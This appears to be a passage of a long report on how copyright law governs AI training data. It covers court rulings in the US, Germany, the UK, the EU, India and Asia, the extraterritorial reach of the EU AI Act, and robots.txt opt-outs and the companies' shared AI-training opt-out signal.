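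Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, explains how Ross trained its software. A contractor wrote some 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The software learned from these labels which passages answer which questions. The contractor's staff wrote the questions using thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters. A headnote is an editor's short statement of a point of law in an opinion. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

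The trial judge reviewed 2,830 headnotes and concluded that any reasonable juror would find that the contractor had copied 2,243 of them. The appeals court had to decide whether headnotes are original enough for copyright, and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Westlaw's editors generally follow the language of the opinion, so Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to it to deserve protection. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) recounts that the court disagreed because the editors had to choose which legal issue to cover, which facts to include and how to state the point concisely.

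On fair use, Ross pointed out that it used the headnotes only for training. The judges called this "minimally transformative at best". Training was an intermediate step towards a service that did the same job as Westlaw. Ross's advertisements compared the two products directly, and some law firms switched to Ross.

Ross lost even though its customers never saw a headnote. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, counted that in Ross's favour, along with the largely factual nature of headnotes. He found that the purpose of the use and the harm to the market outweighed both. That harm included lost fees from selling Westlaw's data for AI training, a kind of loss that Chhabria refused to count four months later.

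The decision's reach is disputed. Ross's engine was not generative, and Montgomery-Reeves notes that it could only return existing passages. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* reports that Bibas had written that "only non-generative AI is before me today". A chatbot writes new text, which was the main reason Alsup found Anthropic's use transformative. Copyright lawyers still expect other parties to test the Third Circuit's reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

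Mills reports the ruling as a general rule that training is not fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. A rule that broad would cover most news and most books, since publishers of both now sell licences to AI companies. Montgomery-Reeves introduces the holding much more narrowly, saying that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

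Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision should concern those defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision, arguing that the court misapplied merger, a doctrine that denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The issue extends beyond headnotes, because if editors own their short restatements of public documents, developers need to separate the documents from the editorial notes around them.

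The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Most of the large AI cases are in California and New York, but many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where copyright owners can sue them. A careful developer can still train on judicial opinions, but should not train on a competitor's notes about them to build a competing product, even if the product never displays the notes.

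A general-purpose chatbot has many uses, so it is harder to compare with Ross. The comparison may be closest for news, if people ask the chatbot what happened today instead of reading a newspaper. A judge in New York now has to consider summary judgment in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief urging him not to rely on Bartz or Kadrey. It argues that training does not serve a transformative purpose, that real licensing markets now exist, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against a developer.

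If he accepts the argument about licensing, American law could move towards requiring payment for just the texts that publishers offer for sale. An abandoned personal blog that nobody licenses would then be safer to copy than a newspaper archive. Mills also reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, accusing it of circumventing technical protections. A developer could lose on such a claim even if its training was fair use.

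### The Hamburg rulings on LAION

The German courts dealt with datasets first. LAION, a non-profit association, published a free list of links to almost six billion images with their captions, and companies have used the list to train image generators. To build it, LAION downloaded the images and ran software to check that the captions matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures on the list. LAION had copied a watermarked preview of it from the public website of a stock photo agency, whose terms of use prohibited automated programs.

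In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, which copyright owners cannot opt out of. LAION qualified because it was preparing a dataset for research and giving it away, even though companies might use it commercially. The court also suggested, without having to decide, that the agency's terms were a valid opt-out from the general exception, because software can now interpret ordinary sentences.

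The appeals court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025, relying on both exceptions. It held that an opt-out must be machine-readable and that Kneschke had not shown that the agency's written prohibition met this requirement when LAION made the copy in 2021. He would have needed evidence that software at the time could recognise such a prohibition and act on it.

The validity of an opt-out therefore depends on its date. An opt-out written as an ordinary sentence, which was invalid in 2021, might be valid in 2026, when a cheap language model can read a website's terms and report whether they forbid mining. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the answer for 2021 may also change. When making new copies, a careful commercial developer should treat a clear refusal in the terms of use as an opt-out. A non-profit research group can copy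 the same pages under the research exception.

Both courts ruled on copying images to check their captions. Neither decided whether the exceptions also cover the training that comes afterwards.

### GEMA v. OpenAI and memorised text

A model memorises a text when training makes each next token so likely that the model can produce the text word for word. If it gives every token in a 100-token verse a probability of 0.99 and picks tokens according to those probabilities, it will produce the whole verse about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At a probability of 0.5 per token, it would practically never do so. Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, and the lyrics of a hit song appear on many websites.

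GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store what they have learned from the training data as a whole, not particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they ask for.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It held that the lyrics were present in the models, so OpenAI had reproduced them there, and that OpenAI infringed again when ChatGPT showed them to users. The court held OpenAI responsible for the answers because such simple prompts had produced them. It accepted that the text and data mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble a dataset, but not lyrics that end up inside the model. Keeping them there, it reasoned, goes beyond analysis and interferes with the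 songwriters' ability to earn money from them.

EU law gives copyright owners control over reproduction "in any form", which supports the court's view. If a model produces a whole song in response to a short request, it must contain the song in some form. But weights don't store a song the way a disk stores a file. A developer can't easily tell in advance which texts a model will memorise, or remove a single song afterwards. If the weights count as a copy, anyone who distributes the model may be distributing the song too, which is a serious problem for companies that publish their weights.

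A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in Getty Images v. Stability AI that a model that stores no copies is not itself an infringing copy. The two rulings are compatible if Stability's model stored no copies and OpenAI's stored the lyrics. Bartz is harder to reconcile with the Munich ruling, because Alsup found the training to be fair use even though he assumed, for the sake of argument, that Claude retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books.

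The Munich judgment came from a court of first instance, and OpenAI could appeal. It binds no other court. But a developer in Germany would be wise to remove duplicate copies of lyrics and poems before training, test whether the finished model can recite them, and get a licence for any it wants to keep. Filtering the model's answers would address only half of the infringement the court found. The ruling gives developers much less reason to leave an ordinary news report out of the training data if the model cannot recite it.

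### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice of the EU has its first case about generative AI. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google after its Gemini chatbot summarised an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about the chatbot's answers and its training.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General advises the judges on how to decide a case, and they often follow the advice but do not have to. Szpunar advises them not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training. He finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, so the Hungarian court does not need the answers to settle the dispute. He adds that the special right EU law gives press publishers covers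 online uses of their publications, and that training is not such a use.

He discusses training anyway, to assist the Court, and warns that some of these views are provisional. In his opinion, training involves reproducing protected works, and Article 4 generally covers it if the developer has lawful access and the owner has not opted out. This is close to Band's reading of the directive and conflicts with Rosati's.

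Szpunar also checks his reading against the three-step test, an international rule for copyright exceptions. Under the test, an exception may apply only in special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. He concludes that the test does not require a narrower reading of Article 4. This matters because the test is the most obvious legal route in Europe for an argument like Chhabria's. An owner could argue that a model whose output floods the market conflicts with the normal exploitation of the works it was trained on.

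Gemini can search the web when a user asks a question, fetch relevant pages and write an answer from them. Szpunar considers this an online use of a press publication, which the publishers' right may restrict. A company could therefore be free to train on an article but still face a claim when its chatbot fetches the article for a user.

If the judges follow Szpunar on his first point, they will not address training, and the scope of Article 4 will remain unsettled. His provisional view would then be the best guide available, but national courts could still depart from it. It is most useful to developers that already copy openly available pages and leave out those with an opt-out, and it offers no support to developers that ignore opt-outs. Szpunar also considers whether EU law can apply to training outside the EU, which bears on the separate question of which country's law governs a model.

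### Courts in Asia

ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI while the case continued. He held that storing ANI's works did not infringe copyright (Prasad, 2026, *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement*). Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright.

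Kishor (2026) reports in *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT* that Bansal treated training as fair dealing. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Bansal also thought language models would become economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources. The same concern is the usual argument for India's proposed blanket licence, but Bansal disagreed with the government paper on licensing.

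ANI has appealed, arguing mainly that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not fair use (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). An American judge may find any purpose fair, while the Indian statute lists purposes such as private research, criticism and reporting current events. Commercial training does not obviously belong on that list, so the appeal has a serious chance of succeeding.

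A judge in India has supported developers' training on published news, but only in an interim order that a higher bench may reverse. OpenAI told the court in 2024 that it had put ANI's website on an internal blocklist, which the later order does not require. ANI's new articles could therefore be missing from OpenAI's training data even though the judge sided with the company.

The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri sued the AI search company Perplexity in August 2025, alleging that it had copied about 120,000 articles. Nikkei and Asahi sued later that month, complaining that Perplexity had ignored their robots.txt files. These suits concern articles fetched to answer users' questions. They could clarify when an AI search service has to obey a robots.txt file, but a victory for the newspapers would not show that Article 30-4 forbids pretraining on the same articles.

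Chinese courts have mostly ruled on what AI services produce. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court refused to order the company to delete training data, since the company had not trained the underlying model. In a second Ultraman case, a court in Hangzhou held a platform liable after users had uploaded pictures of the character to train small add-on models. The Hangzhou court took a more lenient view of training in general, though its remarks on training did not decide the case. Even so, these rulings give developers in China more reason to worry about famous characters in a model's output than about ordinary articles in its training data.

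South Korean courts may give a more direct answer. The broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued the internet company Naver in January 2025 for training its models on their news without permission. Until a Korean court rules on such a claim, a developer there can rely only on the open-ended statutory defence, so licensing broadcast news would be safest.

### Are the courts converging?

The rulings could be moving towards a common rule that developers may train on text they obtained lawfully, as long as the model does not reproduce it for users. The table compares the main rulings with that rule.

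| Ruling | Was a lawful source required? | What about output? | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz | Yes, for the library | No infringing output alleged | None |
| Kadrey | Relevant, but not decisive | No substantial copying shown | Market dilution, if proved |
| Ross | Not the ground of decision | No headnotes shown; Ross still lost | Direct competition |
| LAION, on appeal | Yes, by statute | Not at issue | Valid opt-out, for commercial users |
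| GEMA | Not the ground of decision | Lyrics infringed in answers and in the model | None |
| Szpunar's opinion | Yes | Judged separately from training | Valid opt-out |

The judges come closest to agreeing about output. None has approved a model that outputs long protected passages to users, and both California rulings relied partly on the absence of such copying. The Chinese cases are consistent with this. The judges agree less about memorised text that users never see. Alsup assumed it was there and still ruled for the developer, while the Munich court regarded it as an infringement in itself.

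Legal support for requiring lawful access is weaker than the size of Anthropic's settlement suggests. The EU requires it by statute, but the two California judges disagreed about pirated books, and no American appeals court has resolved the question. Developers may still act as if lawful access were required, since few would risk another $1.5 billion settlement to avoid buying books.

Ross is the clearest counterexample to the common rule. It kept the headnotes out of its answers but still lost, because of its product's purpose. If New York judges apply that reasoning to chatbots, or adopt Chhabria's argument about dilution, a US developer could still need licences even if it bought every text and blocked every copied sentence. European law, as Szpunar reads it, is more permissive, because it allows commercial training on any lawfully accessible text whose owner has not opted out.

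The laws still differ most on opt-outs, and judges can do little about that because the difference comes from statutes. If a newspaper validly opts out, a commercial developer in the EU has to exclude its articles or buy a licence. The Delhi order lets a developer in India use published news for now. No American appeals court has decided what an opt-out means for a general-purpose model, and neither Bartz nor Kadrey makes fair use depend on the owner's consent. Even if every court agreed about piracy and memorised lyrics, developers in different regions could still train on different collections of news.

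## Working out which country's law governs a model

People in countries with different copyright laws can still use the same models, because a company can train a model in a country that allows the copying and then offer it everywhere.

This is possible because copyright is territorial. Suppose a French newspaper has opted out, and a company copies its articles onto servers in Japan and trains a model there. The newspaper sues in Paris. Under an EU regulation called Rome II, the court must apply the law of the country for which the newspaper claims protection. If it claims protection for France, French law applies, but nobody copied anything in France. If it claims protection for Japan, Japanese law applies, and the company can rely on Article 30-4. The newspaper therefore loses under either country's law, unless the court resolves one of the doubts about Article 30-4 in its favor.

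Which law applies here depends on where the servers are, not on the company's nationality. If the same company crawled the web from a rented machine in Frankfurt, it would make its first copies in Germany, where the opt-out has legal effect.

### Training abroad

The lawyer Mattias Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, calls this a loophole in the international copyright system. He argues that developers can easily move datasets and computers almost anywhere, and that copyright would become worthless if they could train in permissive countries and sell in strict ones. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints".

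His own article is an example of the problem. He reserves the text from mining under Article 4 of the EU directive in its first footnote. A commercial developer copying the article in Germany would have to consider whether that footnote is a valid opt-out, while one copying it in Singapore could ignore it.

Rättzén had seen no developer relocate when he wrote. This is only weak evidence against his argument, because most of the largest developers were already in the United States and could try a fair use defence before they needed to move. For others, moving is harder than he suggests. For example, a consortium that trains on a publicly funded European supercomputer couldn't keep using it if it moved its training to Singapore.

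One remedy he discusses is for a country to apply its copyright law to training abroad once the developer sells the model there. He thinks the EU has already done this. He worries that it intrudes on other countries' sovereignty, and that developers would face conflicting laws for a single training run if more countries did the same. Many countries copied the EU's approach to data privacy, and Brazil has signalled that it may also copy the EU's approach to AI and copyright.

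The risk of outright conflict seems smaller than he fears. Japan permits mining but doesn't require it, so a developer can obey both Japanese and EU law by leaving out the text that Europeans have reserved. The costs of complying with several countries' payment rules would add up faster. If India adopted its proposed blanket licence and applied it to foreign training, a developer could owe royalties there for copying that was free where it took place.

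Rättzén's more original suggestion comes from patent law. Suppose a chemist patents a process for making a dye, and a rival uses the process in a country where the patent has no force. International patent rules let the chemist stop the rival from importing the dye into countries where the patent applies, because the patented process produced it directly. A revised copyright treaty could similarly let countries restrict models whose training would have infringed their own copyright laws.

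The comparison is limited because a batch of dye comes from one process, while a language model learns from billions of texts, and any one newspaper contributes very little. Blocking a whole model over one newspaper would be disproportionate, so a workable treaty would probably have to provide for payment instead. Rättzén also considers whether lawmakers should regulate what models produce rather than what they are trained on. That would avoid the dispute over foreign copying, but it would give authors nothing when a model learns from their work without reproducing it.

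### Getty Images v. Stability AI

UK law has a rule that resembles the one for imported dyes. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article can be an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Someone who imports or deals in such an article is liable for secondary infringement if they knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy. Parliament wrote the rule for goods such as pirated books and records, but Getty Images tried to use it against a set of model weights.

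Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had trained the model on its pictures without permission. Stability replied that the processing and hosting took place outside the UK. In December 2023 the judge, Joanna Smith, let the training claim go to trial anyway.

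Getty withdrew that claim during the trial in 2025 because it had found no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim over the model's outputs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty's database claim depended on the abandoned claims and ended with them. Smith later had her order amended to record that she had not decided the training claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The case therefore did not settle whether training a model in the UK infringes copyright.

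The import claim remained. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) recounts Getty's argument that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. On 4 November 2025 Smith accepted part of this argument. She held that an "article" can be intangible, so software stored in the cloud can count as one. But the claim failed because the weights were not a copy of Getty's photographs. Training on the photographs had altered the weights, but the weights had never stored the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over versions of the model that had put its watermarks on some generated images.

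Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. According to Tobitt (2025) in Press Gazette, Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody has made an actual copy. The statute gives Getty some support, because its test depends on what would have happened if someone had made the article in the UK, and it does not separately require the article to contain the work. Smith's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* puts the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

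If the courts accepted Getty's reading of the law, importing almost any large commercial model into the UK would risk infringement, since making one there without licences would carry a similar risk. The UK would then have something close to Rättzén's patent rule without a new treaty. The rule might still not cover the most popular services, because a company that keeps its weights on an American server and sends only answers to London has arguably not imported the model.

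Even if Getty loses, the ruling leaves developers of language models at risk. According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, a developer could infringe by making a model available in the UK if a claimant proves that the model stores protected works. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models do store protected works.

### The EU's condition on selling a model

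Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the European market. They must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and, in particular, to identify and respect opt-outs made under Article 4 of the copyright directive. Companies that publish their weights under an open licence have the same duty. The duty took effect in August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

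Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, applies this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. The stated aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity, because copyright is territorial. His paper *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025) examines whether the Act improperly reaches beyond Europe.

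A recital can help explain an EU law but can't add a duty that its articles don't contain, so much depends on how one reads Article 53. On a narrow reading, it requires companies to comply with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Japan, so a company could ignore opt-outs there and still comply. Under a broader reading, the article singles out opt-outs because legislators wanted companies to respect them wherever they train. The broad reading fits the purpose better, since the narrow one would let a company escape the duty by renting servers abroad. Even on the broad reading, only regulators could enforce the duty, and a newspaper would not obviously gain a right to damages for copying in Japan.

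In Like Company v. Google, the Court of Justice could rule on whether EU copyright law itself can apply to training done abroad, unless it follows Advocate General Szpunar's advice to leave the training questions unanswered. At the hearing, Szpunar asked Google about the applicable law and where the training took place, according to IE-Forum's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright*. He returns to the issue in his opinion, but the Court's press release on the opinion, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), does not mention training abroad.

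In practice, the Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice may matter more than the recital. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its copyright chapter, published in July 2025, signatories promise to:

- adopt a copyright policy and keep it up to date
- have their crawlers copy only lawfully accessible material, without circumventing paywalls, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent large-scale infringers
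- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs
- take proportionate technical measures against infringing outputs, and forbid infringing uses in their terms
- name a contact for copyright owners and handle their complaints

These promises also cover crawling done outside Europe. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Both must still comply with Article 53, but have to show it some other way.

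The crawling promises cover pages that a signatory crawls itself or has others crawl on its behalf. They apply much less to datasets that already exist. If a company downloads an archive that someone else compiled before a newspaper opted out, obeying the newspaper's current robots.txt file will not remove the old articles, which could stay in the corpus even though new crawls skip the site.

### Liability for what users see

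A country can much more easily justify applying its law to answers shown to its own residents. Szpunar concludes that EU law may regulate a chatbot's use of news in its answers without breaching territoriality. In his view, a company is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

He would not restrict the use of facts from an article. According to the Court's press release, he distinguishes an answer that reports those facts from one that recognisably reuses the article's wording, so much that the user no longer needs to read the original. He also asks whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. The judgment should come within about six months of the opinion, according to AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026).

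Lawyers disagree about what connection a foreign service must have with a country for that country's law to apply. Under one approach, the law applies if the service targets people there. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* notes that in an earlier case, which ended without a judgment, Szpunar suggested it might be enough that people in the EU could see the protected content. A company that sells subscriptions in France would probably meet either test.

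Output liability is legally the most secure of the three routes, but it affects the corpus least. A company can block long quotations, stop fetching certain sites or show French users shorter summaries without retraining the model. A user in Paris might then see fewer sentences from *Le Monde* than a user in Chicago but get the same advice about marriage or religion.

### Trained in Japan, hosted in the United States, sold in France

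A hypothetical company trains a language model in Osaka. The training corpus includes 200,000 freely readable articles from a French newspaper whose robots.txt file disallows AI crawlers. The company crawls from Japan, copies the finished weights to a data centre in Virginia and sells subscriptions in France.

Japanese law governs the copying in Osaka, and Article 30-4 probably permits it despite the opt-out, unless the newspaper sells a mining database. French copyright law does not apply, because no one made copies in France.

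American law governs what happens in Virginia. The company did not train the model there, so a US court has no American training to assess under fair use. If the weights contain no protected text, copying them to the data centre does not reproduce the newspaper's articles. If the model has memorised some of the articles, the newspaper could claim that the company made a further copy in Virginia, and fair use would become relevant.

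In France the AI Act applies because the company has placed its model on the EU market, so the company needs a copyright policy. On the broad reading of Article 53, its policy fails because the company ignored the opt-out in Osaka, and with an annual turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million. On the narrow reading, it could defend its policy by pointing out that the copying was lawful in Japan. On either reading, if the chatbot gives a French subscriber long passages from the articles, the newspaper can sue over those answers under French law.

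The company can reduce its risk by removing the 200,000 articles before training. It could also keep them and hope that the narrow reading prevails, or stay out of France. Filtering the chatbot's answers would help with the French copyright claim but not with the alleged breach of Article 53.

### One model or several

The company's choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Let g be the profit that the restricted text adds across all markets, and e the part of that profit earned in the strict market. Let f be the expected cost of selling a model trained on the text in the strict market, including fines and lawsuits. Let c be the cost of training and maintaining a second model. Then:

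- one global model without the text costs g
- one global model with the text costs f
- separate models cost c + e, because the strict market still gets a model without the text

As an illustration, suppose that g is 40, e is 10, f is 60 and c is 100, in millions of euros. Removing the text for everyone costs 40, keeping it for everyone costs 60, and training separate models costs 110, so the company removes the text for everyone. If courts adopt the narrow reading of Article 53 and f falls to 20, it keeps the text for everyone. If f stays at 60 but a second model costs only 15, separate models become the cheapest choice at 25. Whatever the figures, separate models cost less than removing the text everywhere only if g − e, the text's value outside the strict market, is greater than c. A company might also leave the strict market if its profits there are smaller than the cost of the cheapest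 option.

Pretraining a leading model is very expensive, so c is high. Separate versions are more plausible when the model is small, or when the developer can cheaply change one model's behaviour through post-training.

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it outside the UK, under looser rules, and people in the UK used the same model as everyone else. American companies also sell their chatbots in Britain, although a British company would legally need licences to copy the same articles in the UK.

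Large developers that obey robots.txt worldwide, but don't seek permission from publishers who haven't opted out, are applying something like the EU's rule everywhere. OpenAI, for example, has let website owners block its training crawler through robots.txt since 2023. A publisher in Singapore can use the same instruction as one in Spain, even though Singapore law gives it no force. This approach is still less strict than the law in the UK and Australia, which require a licence for commercial training even where the publisher has not opted out.

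Few, if any, large developers seem to have trained a separate model for one region because of copyright law. Meta came close to a regional split in 2024, when the licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models excluded people and companies based in the EU. But the exclusion followed a dispute over European regulation, mainly privacy, and Meta did not train a European version.

Regional differences in AI values are more likely to come from different developers than from one developer with several models. Europe's publicly funded consortia train their models on European machines under European law, while their American competitors can copy training material under fair use and sell their models in the same market.

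## Estimating which texts a legal rule removes

A European consortium that has to honour opt-outs and an American company that relies on fair use start from the same web. Whether their models could differ in values depends on which pages the consortium has to leave out, how much text they contain and what they are about. The statute alone doesn't settle this, because the same EU rule could remove most of a country's newspapers or little more than its online shops, depending on who opts out.

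### From a rule to a list

Developers rarely publish their training corpora, let alone the texts they left out. An outsider can still estimate the missing texts in four steps:

1. Choose a starting collection, such as a recent crawl by Common Crawl, to represent what the developer would copy if no rule applied.
2. Mark every text that the rule bars this developer from copying, as things stood on the day of the crawl.
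3. Unmark the texts that the developer can get another way, for example under a licence, from a second site that carries the same article, or from an archive older than the opt-out.
4. Apply the usual filters for duplicates and junk to the collection with and without the marked texts, and compare what is left, counting tokens as well as sites.

Which texts to mark as removed depends on the law. The task is simple for a British company, because everything still in copyright needs a licence. A company in Singapore would mainly mark texts behind paywalls it would have to circumvent. The EU's rule takes the most work, because each rights holder can choose whether to opt out of mining and someone has to check each choice.

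Suppose a collection contains a million news articles and publishers have barred crawlers from 400,000 of them. The developer's crawler obeys 95 per cent of the bars, so it skips 380,000 articles. If the developer obtains 30 per cent of those through licences or copies elsewhere, 266,000 are still missing. In this invented example, a count of opt-outs would overstate the loss by 134,000 articles.

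### How a crawler reads an opt-out

Before copying pages from a site, an obedient crawler requests the site's robots.txt file. The file consists of groups, and each group names a crawler and lists paths. An imaginary newspaper might publish this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, follows only the group that names it. The single slash in that group blocks the whole site, but the longest matching path takes priority, so GPTBot may copy only the press pages. No group names CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so it follows the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to all other crawlers, and may copy everything except the drafts. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may assume that there are no restrictions.

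This newspaper has blocked OpenAI's crawler, but OpenAI could still find the articles in Common Crawl's archive. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) studied websites in five EU countries and found that many opt-outs are incomplete. Among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, 20 to 42 per cent, depending on the country, named only one operator's crawlers. Between 18 and 53 per cent also blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Two developers under the same law can therefore be missing different texts.

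An incomplete list of blocked crawlers may also be legally weak. In a 2024 case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

Publishers have many other ways to refuse. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, recommends thirteen techniques in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. But Lawenda found that crawler rules in robots.txt and Content Signals, a line that the network company Cloudflare introduced for the same file, made up more than 93 per cent of opt-outs in every country. A protocol designed for reserving mining rights accounted for less than 2 per cent.

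By Lawenda's figures, the German argument about plain-language opt-outs affects few sites. Advocate General Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out and thinks terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Even in Germany, where two thirds of sites link to a page of terms, opt-outs found only in those terms would add about 5 per cent to the total. A researcher who reads only robots.txt files will therefore miss few sites, although a single large publisher among them could still matter.

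### Work on a common signal

A publisher that wants to refuse all AI training currently has to keep up with a growing list of crawler names. The European Commission, an internet standards body and four large AI companies are each working on a simpler way to opt out.

The Commission consulted from December 2025 to January 2026 on which opt-out protocols developers should recognise under the AI Act and its code of practice. It had published no list by October 2026, according to Lawenda. National groups have developed their own standards. PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers* describes a Czech standard, first drafted in 2023 and updated in March 2026, that covers live AI answers as well as training.

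The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces the group partly to the drafting of the EU code. The group has two main documents, one defining the uses a site can refuse and the other explaining how to write the refusal into robots.txt.

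The group has struggled most with definitions. Search engines now train and use AI models themselves, so a preference that allows search but not AI is hard to express precisely. According to IETF notes, the group failed to agree in what was meant to be a final review and moved its deadlines to August 2026. That month, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning that the draft did not reflect the group's consensus. Cooper reports that by November the group had nearly agreed on "AI training" and "search" but was still arguing about how to describe live use of web pages in answers.

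The group was still working in late November. Nottingham (2026) told members on behalf of the group's chairs, in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, that sustained arguments about competition law were out of scope. Whatever the group agrees on will provide a way to state a preference but no technical means of enforcing it.

The four companies did not wait. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a shared signal designed by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes an ordinary robots.txt group that names a purpose where the crawler's name would normally go:

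```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

These two lines refuse AI training across the whole site, for every company that honours the signal. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) explains that the asterisk group never matches the new name, so existing files don't count and a site has to add the lines itself. Blocks on individual crawlers remain valid, and OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to keep respecting them.

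None of the four companies honoured the signal when they announced it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) gives 1 February 2027 as Microsoft's start date and early 2027 as Google's. OpenAI has said only "in the coming months", and Anthropic has begun the work but hasn't named a date. Google will also treat the signal as a refusal to appear in Gemini answers that draw on web pages, which may deter publishers who want to refuse training but still be found through Gemini.

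The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, though Cooper thinks adoption by companies of this size could make it the standard in practice. Meta has not committed to it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects that the proposal treats training as permitted unless a site refuses (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). EU law has the same default for commercial mining, while British law forbids it without permission.

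The signal applies wherever a company trains its models, as does a block on a single crawler. If sites adopt the signal and the four companies keep their promises, which texts are missing from a model's training data will depend mainly on which company trained it.

### Who opts out in five EU countries

In October 2026 Lawenda's crawler visited every site on Common Crawl's lists for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3 per cent) had opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic.

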